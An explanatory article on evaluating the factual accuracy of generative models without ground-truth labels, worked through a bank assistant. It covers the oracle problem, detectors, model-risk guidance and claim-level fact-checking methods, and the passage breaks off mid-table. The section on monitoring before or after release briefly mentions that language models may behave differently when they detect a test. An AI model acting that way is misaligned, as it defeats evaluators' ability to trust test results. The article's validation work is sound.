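# Evaluating the factual accuracy of generative models without ground-truth labels

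## What it means to check facts without an answer key

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. The large language models behind chatbots generate text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Training makes the result fluent and often true, but no step in the process checks the finished sentence against the facts, so a false sentence can read as fluently as a true one. Anyone who deploys such a model needs to know how often its answers are wrong and whether that rate is changing.

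Developers usually measure a model's factual accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. They compare the model's answers with the references to judge each one true or false. These trusted verdicts are called ground-truth labels. Once the model is in service, the questions come from the public, and nobody has written the answers in advance. Evaluation without ground-truth labels is the attempt to measure factual accuracy with trusted verdicts on few or none of the outputs.

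Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant that gives 10,000 answers a week about fees, products and rules. For each question, a search step picks passages from the bank's own documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. An employee could verify one answer in perhaps ten minutes, so verifying all of them would take about 1,700 hours a week, or more than forty full-time employees. Real banks face the same difficulty. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking* (Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant named Ava and argues that classical model validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, falls short for systems of this type.

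### Why a reference answer is hard to come by

Most questions have many right answers. A customer who asks what an overdraft costs might be told the monthly fee, or the fee and the day the bank charges it. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers, treats it as normal that asking the same question twice yields two different paragraphs, both defensible.

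Variation also makes the comparison unreliable when a reference exists. If the reference contains only the fee, an answer that also gives the charging day includes a true detail that the reference lacks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 question-answer pairs that people had labelled by hand. Automatic graders often marked correct answers as wrong because the answers contained true additions. When the researchers removed the additions, the share of correct answers rejected under a strict grading instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

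Customers also ask questions that no test author foresaw, and writing reference answers afterwards is slow. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds that specialised questions need specialist labellers, and that no labels exist in advance for deployed systems that answer open-ended queries autonomously.

Answer keys also go out of date as facts change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up the current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini, the most affected model overall, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. These figures are approximate, because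 an automatic search supplied the "current" answers and human reviewers found only about 90% of those accurate. Still, an answer key for the bank's fees would need updating whenever the fees changed.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. A test oracle is a procedure for telling whether a program behaves correctly, and the oracle problem is the lack of one that is reliable and takes little effort to use. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) survey several decades of work on this problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define a "ground truth" oracle as one that always gives the right verdict, and note that nobody can have one in all but trivial cases. In the extreme case, people write a program because they do not know the answer, and such a program is called non-testable.

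The bank does have an oracle, because its staff can look up a fee, but using it is expensive. The survey describes cheaper substitutes, and later methods for language models build on all of them. A partial oracle gives verdicts on only some inputs. For instance, the bank could automatically reject any answer with an interest rate that isn't in the current price list, but this check wouldn't help with answers that don't mention a rate. Metamorphic testing builds partial oracles from known relations between the answers to related questions. A pseudo-oracle is a second program written independently by another team, so a disagreement between the two programs points to a fault in at least one of them. If these methods aren't enough, a person has to judge the answer.

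Human verdicts have limits too, so a ground-truth label is in practice the result of a procedure that people have decided to trust. Valjakka's team had a second person relabel 300 of their question-answer pairs, and agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is strong agreement for short factual questions, but two careful people still differed on some answers.

### What may be missing

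"No ground truth" can mean that the bank lacks any of several things, and the choice of method depends on which. It may lack a reference answer for each output, as it does for nearly all of its 10,000 answers. It may lack a trusted body of sources. It has a price list for fees, for example, but may have nothing on how another bank handles a transfer. Or it may lack a later outcome that settles whether an answer was right. If the assistant promises that a payment will arrive on Thursday, the account records show by Friday whether it did, but few answers can be checked this way. Customer complaints don't reliably settle the matter either, because customers may miss a wrong figure or dispute a correct one.

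| What the bank has | What it can do | Errors likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Compare the output with it | Errors that agree with an outdated reference |
| Trusted sources, no reference answer | Check each claim against the sources | Errors in the sources; claims on which they have nothing |
| A later outcome only | Score old answers when the outcome is known | Errors with no visible consequence; all recent errors |
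| None of these | Sample the model repeatedly, read its confidence, rephrase the question, ask other models | Errors that the model, or all the models, make consistently |

The methods in the last row need the least, so they can be used most widely, but they measure only a symptom of error. *The System Hallucination Scale* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that look for inconsistency between repeated answers cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. In every row, the bank can also pay experts to research a sample of answers from scratch, which produces true labels, but only a few.

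### Factuality and groundedness

Sources can be wrong, so an answer can match its source and still be false. On 1 December 2025 the UK deposit protection limit, the most that customers get back if their bank fails, rose from £85,000 to £120,000. Banks had until the end of May 2026 to update their information sheets for depositors, according to the Bank of England's *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025). Suppose the invented bank is British, and in January 2026 a customer asks how much of her savings is safe. The search step finds the old sheet, and the assistant faithfully reports the £85,000 limit it gives.

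Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world; groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether the given documents support it. The answer in this example is grounded, because the document the system received supports it, but it is false. If the model had used its training to answer £120,000 despite receiving the same old sheet, the answer would have been true but ungrounded. An automatic check against the sheet would pass the false answer and flag the true one. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and note that most benchmarks for systems that answer from retrieved documents test only groundedness.

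Outdated documents can make a model's answers less accurate. In one benchmark that Jiang and colleagues examined, each question comes with a supporting passage. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the old reference answers, by 2.7 percentage points. When the model was given the passages, its answers matched the old ones more often, by 12.2 points. So a bank that improves its assistant's groundedness without updating its documents may make the answers less accurate.

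People commonly call all such failures hallucinations, which blurs the distinction. Fadeeva's group reserves the word for factual errors, while other researchers apply it to anything that the retrieved text does not support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as inconsistency with the training data or the input. By that definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. The cause makes no difference to the bank's customer. Any wrong figure counts towards the error rate, which is the share of outputs that are factually wrong.

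### Catching wrong answers and counting them

The bank wants a checking method that flags individual wrong answers, so that someone can correct them, and estimates the error rate of the whole system. A method that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the other.

Suppose that 400 of the week's 10,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 4%, but nobody at the bank knows this. The bank buys a detector, an automatic method that scores each answer for how likely it is to be wrong and flags those above a threshold. The detector flags 90% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity), or 360 of 400, and 5% of the right answers (its false-flag rate), or 480 of 9,600. Staff who read the 840 flagged answers will see 90% of the errors and can skip the other 9,160 answers, which helps greatly with corrections. But a manager who takes the flagged share for the error rate will report 8.4%, more than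 double the true rate.

Conversely, a detector can get the number of errors right while identifying few of them. If it flags 400 answers at random, the count is exactly right, but on average only 16 of the flagged answers are wrong. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) explains why this can happen. The accuracy of the flags depends on the sum of missed errors and false flags, whereas the accuracy of the count depends only on the difference between them. On average, the random detector misses 384 errors and raises 384 false flags, which cancel in the count.

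The same thing happens with real methods. The answers that Valjakka and colleagues labelled included 300 from the model Llama-3-8B, of which 134 were wrong. BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, missed 51 of the wrong answers and flagged 50 of the right ones. It misjudged a third of the answers, yet its estimate of the error rate was 44.3%, against a true 44.7%. A much stronger grader, the language model GPT-5.4, missed only one wrong answer but flagged 110 right ones, for an estimated error rate of 81%. It had been instructed to reject anything the reference answer did not support. When instructed to reject only contradictions and false claims, it missed 13 wrong answers and flagged 20 right ones, for an estimate of 47%. Both methods used reference answers, which the bank does not have.

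BERTScore's accurate count was also luck of a particular kind. For any detector, on average,

flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × false-flag rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the equivalent formula for accuracy and show that an imperfect judge's raw count is right at one level of accuracy at most. BERTScore's sensitivity in the example was 62% and its false-flag rate 30%. If both figures carried over to the bank, where 4% of answers are wrong, the same method would flag about 31% of them. (Lee's group treats "correct" as the positive verdict, so what they call specificity is sensitivity here.)

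Both of these rates depend on where the threshold lies. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong output as more suspect than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would not change this result, because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers for review. Even when the AUROC is perfect, the error rate remains unknown.

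Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match the share of answers at each score that are correct. If the assistant attaches 95% confidence to 200 answers, about 190 of them should be correct, and if only 160 are, it is overconfident. With perfect calibration, the error rate would be easy to calculate, since an average confidence of 96% would imply an error rate of 4%, but establishing that a model is calibrated requires labels.

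The remaining measure, the confidence interval, describes how far to trust an estimate from a sample. Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 8 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%, or 200 to 800 wrong answers a week. If the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Even a sample with no errors leaves uncertainty. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) calculates in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that zero failures in 12 independent trials still allow a failure rate as high as about 22%, and that lowering this bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If the bank tested 12 randomly drawn customer questions before launch and every answer was right, the assistant could still be giving about 2,200 wrong answers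 a week.

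## How model validation and independent review apply to generative systems

Model validation is how banks decide, often on incomplete evidence, whether a model is accurate enough to use. It developed around models that produce numbers, such as credit models, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described the procedure in guidance known as SR 11-7. Supervisors in other countries built on its principles, as Breeden (2025) notes in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*.

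On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. Validation still has three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The agencies also kept the requirement of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts with the competence, independence and standing to bring about changes. They excluded generative AI from the new guidance, but the three parts still help show which of a validator's methods can be applied to a language model.

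### From a credit model to a language model

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines whether the design makes sense. For a credit model, the validator asks why the developers chose each input, such as income, existing debts or missed payments, and whether the borrowers in the data resemble future applicants. If the model assigns a lower risk to people who have missed more payments, something is probably wrong. A large language model has billions of parameters with no individual meaning that a validator could check in this way. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The bank's validators can still examine the system around the language model: which documents the search step covers, how it ranks passages, and what the assistant should do when it finds nothing.

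Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The validator expects about 30 defaults, and if the model is right and the borrowers default independently, the number will rarely fall below 19 or above 41. If 55 borrowers default, the model underestimates the risk. The bank's accounts already record every default, so the validator doesn't have to collect the outcomes separately.

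This is the hardest part of validation to apply to a language model. When the assistant tells a customer that an overdraft costs £10 a month, usually nothing happens later to show whether the answer was right. An employee has to look up the fee, so checking each answer takes staff time.

In ongoing monitoring, validators check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. A credit validator may have to wait a year to see which borrowers default, but in the meantime a shift in applicants' incomes can serve as a warning. The assistant's validators have similar warnings, such as a change in the topics customers ask about, but they won't learn whether its answers were correct unless someone pays to have them checked. They also have more changes to watch for, because the bank may edit its documents and the vendor may replace the language model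 with a new version.

### What the rules require

SR 26-2 covers methods that process input data into "quantitative estimates", and a paragraph about overdraft fees hardly fits that description. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for systems outside the document's scope. A bank in the United States therefore still has to govern its assistant, but SR 26-2 does not specify how.

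Even where the guidance applies, the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". The request was still planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by the consultancy CRA.

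An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, supports removing a framework that did not fit language models but warns that leaving nothing in its place is a risk. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI and how they subject it to effective challenge. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

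In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the term the federal government had adopted for AI that autumn. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other kinds. Four of its sixteen components bear directly on validation: model risk management, performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge.

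*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for validating such systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the potential consequences of an error, how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary, and its reliance on outside vendors. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and the rigour and independence of testing may depend on the stakes.

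The OCC bases the strength of controls on consequences rather than technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the bank's validators should test answers about deposit protection more rigorously than answers about branch opening hours. None of this binds the bank. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

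Other countries set the scope differently. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that writes text. Canada's guideline E-23, finalized in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents.

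### Human-Calibrated Automated Testing

These documents set out principles and leave the choice of tests to the bank. Two papers propose specific tests, one by staff of the American bank Wells Fargo and the other by Wells Fargo staff with colleagues from the software company H2O.ai. The joint paper, *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on systems that answer from a defined collection of documents, as the bank's assistant does. A limited collection makes it feasible to test every topic.

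The first step is to write test questions. A program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things have similar lists. It then shortens the lists and groups similar passages into topics. The validator draws passages from every topic (stratified sampling), and a language model writes questions about them. Some questions test a single fact, while others require information from several passages. Suppose the bank has 5,000 passages, 50 of them about deposit protection. A simple random sample of 200 would include about two of those 50, but with stratified sampling the validator can choose to take 20 because the topic matters.

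Questions written from the documents may differ from those customers ask. For example, no passage explains how another bank handles a transfer, so questions written from the documents would never cover it. Sudjianto's team therefore adds robustness tests that use deliberately misleading information, spelling mistakes or colloquial wording, and questions on topics missing from the collection.

The second step is to score the answers automatically. The scores cover the relevance of the retrieved passages, the relevance of the answer, its completeness and its groundedness. To score groundedness, the program compares every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the retrieved passages. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each answer sentence keeps its highest similarity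 to any passage sentence, and the answer's score is the average of these:

groundedness = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ),

where a₁ to aₖ are the sentences of the answer and the cⱼ are those of the passages. If one sentence scores 0.95 and another 0.45, the answer scores 0.70, and the validator looks first at the second sentence for an unsupported statement.

Similarity scores are poor at detecting wrong figures. "The monthly fee is £5" and "The monthly fee is £15" may have nearly the same embedding, though at most one is right. The paper's second measure of groundedness, which suits such cases better, uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both measures compare the answer only with the retrieved documents, so the outdated deposit limit would still pass.

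In the third step, people judge a sample of the answers. A statistical model uses their verdicts to convert each automatic score into the probability that a person would approve the answer, and a further check picks out uncertain cases for review. In the last step, the validator looks for weak spots by comparing scores across topics, then across combinations of topic and question type. For example, the assistant might do well overall on fee questions and on questions that need several passages, but fail on fee questions that need several passages.

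With 12 topics and 4 question types, there are 48 combinations, so a test of 480 questions has only ten for each. Even if all ten answers are right, the error rate for that combination could be as high as about 26%, by the same calculation that gave 22% for twelve trials. A few of the 48 combinations are also likely to look bad by chance, so a poor result is a reason to test that combination again with fresh questions.

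The paper illustrates the framework with plots but reports no experiment on how many real errors the framework finds, or on whether systems that pass later answer customers accurately. Sudjianto and colleagues also warn that poorly defined topics would leave gaps in the test, and that the human sample may be too small or too uniform. The framework is best read as a well-organised plan for validation, and nobody has yet measured how well it works.

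### Eleven tests of conceptual soundness and outcomes

The second paper, *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), starts from SR 11-7 and lists eleven tests for a validator to run, six under conceptual soundness and five under outcomes analysis. It treats ongoing monitoring separately. The table applies the eleven tests to the bank's assistant.

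| Part | Test | Example for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Literature review | Known weaknesses of the chosen language model |
| Conceptual soundness | Data quality | Whether test questions resemble customers' questions; whether human labels are reliable |
| Conceptual soundness | Model specification | Reasons for the instructions and settings |
| Conceptual soundness | Explainability | The passage behind each stated fee |
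| Conceptual soundness | Fairness | Whether answers differ with the customer's apparent age or sex |
| Conceptual soundness | Benchmarking | Comparison with a simpler or stronger system |
| Outcomes analysis | Performance and replication | Quality scores; whether a repeated test gives the same result |
| Outcomes analysis | Robustness | Effect of misspelt questions or reordered passages |
| Outcomes analysis | Weakness detection | Topics with unusually poor answers |
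| Outcomes analysis | Hallucination detection | Fees that no document supports |
| Outcomes analysis | Toxicity detection | Offensive language |

Benchmarking the generative assistant against a simpler tool deserves particular attention. The bank could build a search tool that shows customers the relevant passage without rewriting it. This tool can still find the wrong passage or an outdated one, but it cannot misquote the passage it finds. If customers get the right information as often from the search tool as from the assistant, the bank needs another reason to use the assistant, such as convenience, because generating text adds a source of error.

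Replicating a credit model's results is routine because the same application data give the same score. A language model usually chooses among likely continuations at random, so a validator who repeats a test may get different answers. Bhattacharyya's team asks developers to record every setting, including those of the random number generator. If the results still can't be replicated exactly, the validator should measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

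The paper defines hallucinations as plausible but incorrect or nonsensical output and lists three automatic methods for detecting them: natural language inference, checking for inconsistency between repeated answers, and having a language model write and answer verification questions. Because these methods make mistakes, the paper treats a human check of a sample as always necessary. Checking only a sample reduces the cost that made outcomes analysis difficult but does not eliminate it.

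Validators also compare the assistant's behaviour in the test environment with its behaviour in service. They review the plan for ongoing monitoring, which should include measures, acceptable limits and what to do when performance is poor. The paper reports no trial of the whole scheme, and neither does the framework from Sudjianto's team, which the paper cites and with which it shares an author. The list hardly changes now that SR 26-2 has replaced SR 11-7, because SR 26-2 keeps the categories the list is based on.

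### Models bought from a vendor

Most banks do not train their own large language models. For conventional models, SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still calls for validation by the bank's staff or by outsiders. Validators should learn what they can about the design and development data, compare outputs with outcomes, and document any changes made to adapt the product to the bank.

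Validators can see much less of a language model's design than of a conventional model's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the training data, because there is so much of it. Breeden advises banks to document what they or their suppliers add to the base model, such as instructions and data for further training, instead of trying to audit the base model. He also wants vendors to notify users of every version change. His advice is realistic, but following it does not let the bank establish from the design why the model should be accurate about bank fees. The bank therefore has to rely more on outcomes analysis to justify using the model, and that evidence is expensive to gather.

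The bank also cannot know whether the vendor trained the model on a public benchmark's questions, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. Its validators should therefore write their own questions and keep them private. They should also test the complete assistant, since an accurate language model can still give wrong answers if the search step supplies the wrong passage.

### Validating the grader

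An automatic grader is a model, and the bank needs evidence that it works. SR 26-2 seems to cover a grader that uses embeddings to give each answer a groundedness score, because that grader produces a quantitative estimate and is not generative. The guidance does not cover the assistant being graded or a language model used as a grader, because both are generative, though a language-model grader can be just as wrong as an embedding-based one.

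The three parts of validation work better for the grader than for the assistant. A validator can check the grader's conceptual soundness by testing it on cases with a known result. A completeness measure in the paper by Sudjianto and colleagues shows why this is worthwhile. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of sentences into another, where similar sentences are close together. To simplify the calculation, the paper suggests using the average distance over all pairs of sentences. Suppose a source has two sentences a distance of 1 apart, and the answer copies both. The Wasserstein distance is 0, because each sentence matches its copy. The average over the four pairs is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so a perfect copy appears incomplete.

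Outcomes analysis is also possible, because a grader should predict a careful person's verdict, and the bank can obtain a few hundred such verdicts to compare with the grader's. Without this check the error can be very large, as it was when GPT-5.4 graded answers under the strict instruction. Validators should repeat the comparison when the grader's version or instructions change, and when the assistant starts to produce a different kind of answer.

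A grader can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. Sudjianto and colleagues cite this as one reason to avoid using language models as judges, along with the difficulty of explaining their verdicts to a regulator. Breeden thinks that the danger comes mostly from vague questions, such as whether a message is ethical, and that a judge can avoid it by checking specific statements. This is plausible for fees, which a program can compare with a database, but less so for questions on which the bank has no record.

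### Who counts as independent

Developers test their own credit model first, and then a separate validation team reviews their work and runs its own tests. Internal auditors check whether this process is rigorous, generally without repeating it. In SR 26-2, the agencies give more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' position in the organisation, but reviewers still need enough independence to remain objective. People disagree about who can provide that independence. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers warn the United States is replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence.

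A validation team that is independent of a generative system's developers may still rely on evidence that is not independent. For example, the same language model might power a bank's assistant, write the test questions and grade the answers. If that model makes errors about how overdraft interest accrues, it may write few questions that expose them and mark the wrong answers as correct. The team could reduce this risk by using a different model for each task and having product specialists write some of the questions. A vendor's own test results are not independent either, and Breeden notes that the vendor's safeguards may not match the bank's obligations or risk tolerance.

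Effective challenge also requires expertise in both language models and the bank's products. A specialist in language models may not notice that a quoted fee applies only to business accounts. Finally, reviewers need enough standing to delay a launch or withdraw the assistant, and withdrawing it is difficult once a department depends on it.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Breeden, who heads a company that sells AI monitoring, argues that monitoring should replace validation before release as the main control. He reasons that a validation describes a system on one date, but the system's behaviour may change and customers will ask questions that no tester thought of. He adds that language models may respond differently when they detect a test, but the study he cites used personality questionnaires, so it is weak evidence about how a bank's assistant answers questions on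 fees. Because people who watch for rare errors tend to miss them, he wants a second language model to screen the assistant's messages and pass doubtful ones to a person.

Most deployed language models keep the same parameters until someone updates them, so his premise that they learn continuously from new data is usually wrong. His other reasons still hold, because customers, documents and model versions change. Even without such changes, a test can miss a class of questions. Suppose 80% of customers' questions resemble those in the bank's test, and the assistant gets 2% of these and 12% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, twice the error rate in the test.

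Monitoring is not enough on its own, however, because it also lacks verdicts on which answers are correct. A screening model that has never been compared with human judgements may show a steady error rate while the true rate rises. Before release, the bank needs to establish how accurate its monitor is and what counts as normal performance. Breeden wants validators to define the monitoring measures in advance, and both testing papers provide for monitoring after release. He also accepts that systems which answer from retrieved documents suit traditional validation better than general language models do. For the bank's assistant, the disagreement is therefore mostly about where to put effort. The bank can sensibly use tests before release to find weak spots and check the grader, and use real customers' questions to estimate the error rate in service.

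A bank may also have to release a model before its validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. For the models SR 26-2 covers, the agencies then recommend telling the people concerned about the model's limitations and applying controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank could likewise limit its assistant to questions about opening hours and fees while staff handle questions about deposit protection.

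Breeden wants the bank to set limits in advance for when monitoring results should lead it to switch the assistant off, and to keep a fallback ready, because managers without a working alternative will be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running. If employees are the fallback and each question takes them six minutes, 10,000 questions a week would require 1,000 hours a week, or about 27 full-time employees who are already trained. A cheaper fallback is a challenger model, which handles a small share of the work alongside the main system. The plain search tool from the benchmarking test could serve as the challenger. If it handled 5% of questions, or 500 a week, the bank would know that it works and could compare its results with the assistant's before having to rely on it.

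## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them against sources

If the bank has trusted documents but no reference answers, it can check what the assistant tells customers against those documents. A single verdict on a whole answer isn't very informative, because an answer often contains both true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Many automatic fact-checkers therefore split an answer into short claims, look for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts.

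### The steps, applied to one answer

Suppose a customer asks about overdrafts and the assistant replies: "An overdraft can be a handy safety net. It costs £10 a month, which we take on the first working day. You can apply in the app once you've held your account for three months. Most other banks charge more."

A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, the amount of a bank fee and the day the bank charges it become separate claims, because one may be right and the other wrong.

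Each claim then has to make sense on its own. Nobody can look up "It costs £10 a month" without knowing what "it" refers to, so the program rewrites the claim as "An arranged overdraft costs £10 a month". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) avoids a separate rewriting step by showing the model a few neighbouring sentences while it extracts claims from each sentence.

The program also drops whatever it can't check. Song's team keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. This rule excludes "a handy safety net" because it is an opinion.

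For each remaining claim, a search step finds evidence, in this case in the bank's own documents, and a model compares the claim with that evidence. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. They count it as contradicted if the evidence contradicts some part and nothing backs that part. In all other cases the claim is undecided, either because evidence is missing or because the sources disagree.

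| Claim | Evidence in the bank's documents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An arranged overdraft costs £10 a month | Price list: £10 a month | Supported |
| The bank takes the fee on the first working day of the month | Account terms: last working day | Contradicted |
| Customers can apply for an overdraft in the app | App guide: the same | Supported |
| Applicants must have held their account for three months | Lending rules: three months | Supported |
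| Most other banks charge more | None | Undecided |

How to combine the verdicts depends on the purpose. To decide whether the answer needs correcting, one contradicted claim is enough. To score the model, Min's group uses factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims.

The answer above scores 3/5, or 60%. If the bank left out the undecided claim, the score would be 3/4, or 75%.

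Precision takes no account of what an answer omits. The reply "An overdraft costs £10 a month" would score 100%, although it doesn't tell the customer how to apply. A measure called F1@K also rewards coverage. With S supported claims out of N, and K as the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage,

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

If K is 4, the longer answer has a precision of 0.60 and a coverage of 0.75, so it scores 0.67. The one-claim reply has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so it scores 0.40.

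The score depends heavily on K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on one set of questions with K at 64, and 66.4 with K at 178. Song's team sets K to the median number of claims across the tested models' answers, and acknowledges that this penalises short, relevant answers when other models write long ones. A customer who asks only for the monthly fee needs one fact, so the bank would have to set K separately for each type of question.

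### From wrong claims to wrong answers

A low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of claims are false, errors are independent, and each answer contains ten claims, about 18% of answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will contain at least one false claim. The bank would send out roughly 1,830 faulty answers a week. To keep faulty answers at 4%, it would need a per-claim error rate of about 0.4%.

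Fewer answers are faulty when errors cluster. The week's 10,000 answers contain 100,000 claims at ten claims each, and 2,000 of those claims are wrong at a 2% error rate. If every faulty answer had five wrong claims, only 400 answers would be faulty.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked for such clustering in biographies by GPT-4o. Errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart were almost uncorrelated. But the calculation subtracts each biography's average error rate, so it cannot show whether some biographies contain far more errors than others. Min's group found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% in biographies of the best-known people to 16% in those of the most obscure. The bank should therefore count faulty answers directly instead of estimating their number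 from the per-claim rate.

The checker's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and the bank flags any answer with a rejected claim, the bank will flag about 26% of entirely correct ten-claim answers.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min's group developed its method on biographies of 183 people, written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and others checked the claims against English Wikipedia. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check. When two freelancers checked the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

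To avoid the cost of human checking, the group also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to judge whether each claim is true. The paper reports that its estimates fall within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but only with the best variant for each system. A variant based on a Llama model was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI, while one that used ChatGPT as the checker was off by 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 0.8 for PerplexityAI. Without human labels for a new system, a user would not know which variant to trust.

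ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, even where its overall estimate was worse. Most of its errors were unsupported claims that it marked as supported, so they didn't cancel out in the total.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits sentences into claims with nearly the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites each claim to stand alone, and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. It then runs five searches per claim by default.

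Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with human verdicts on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with free use of the internet judged each claim, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. They also tested their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
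|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
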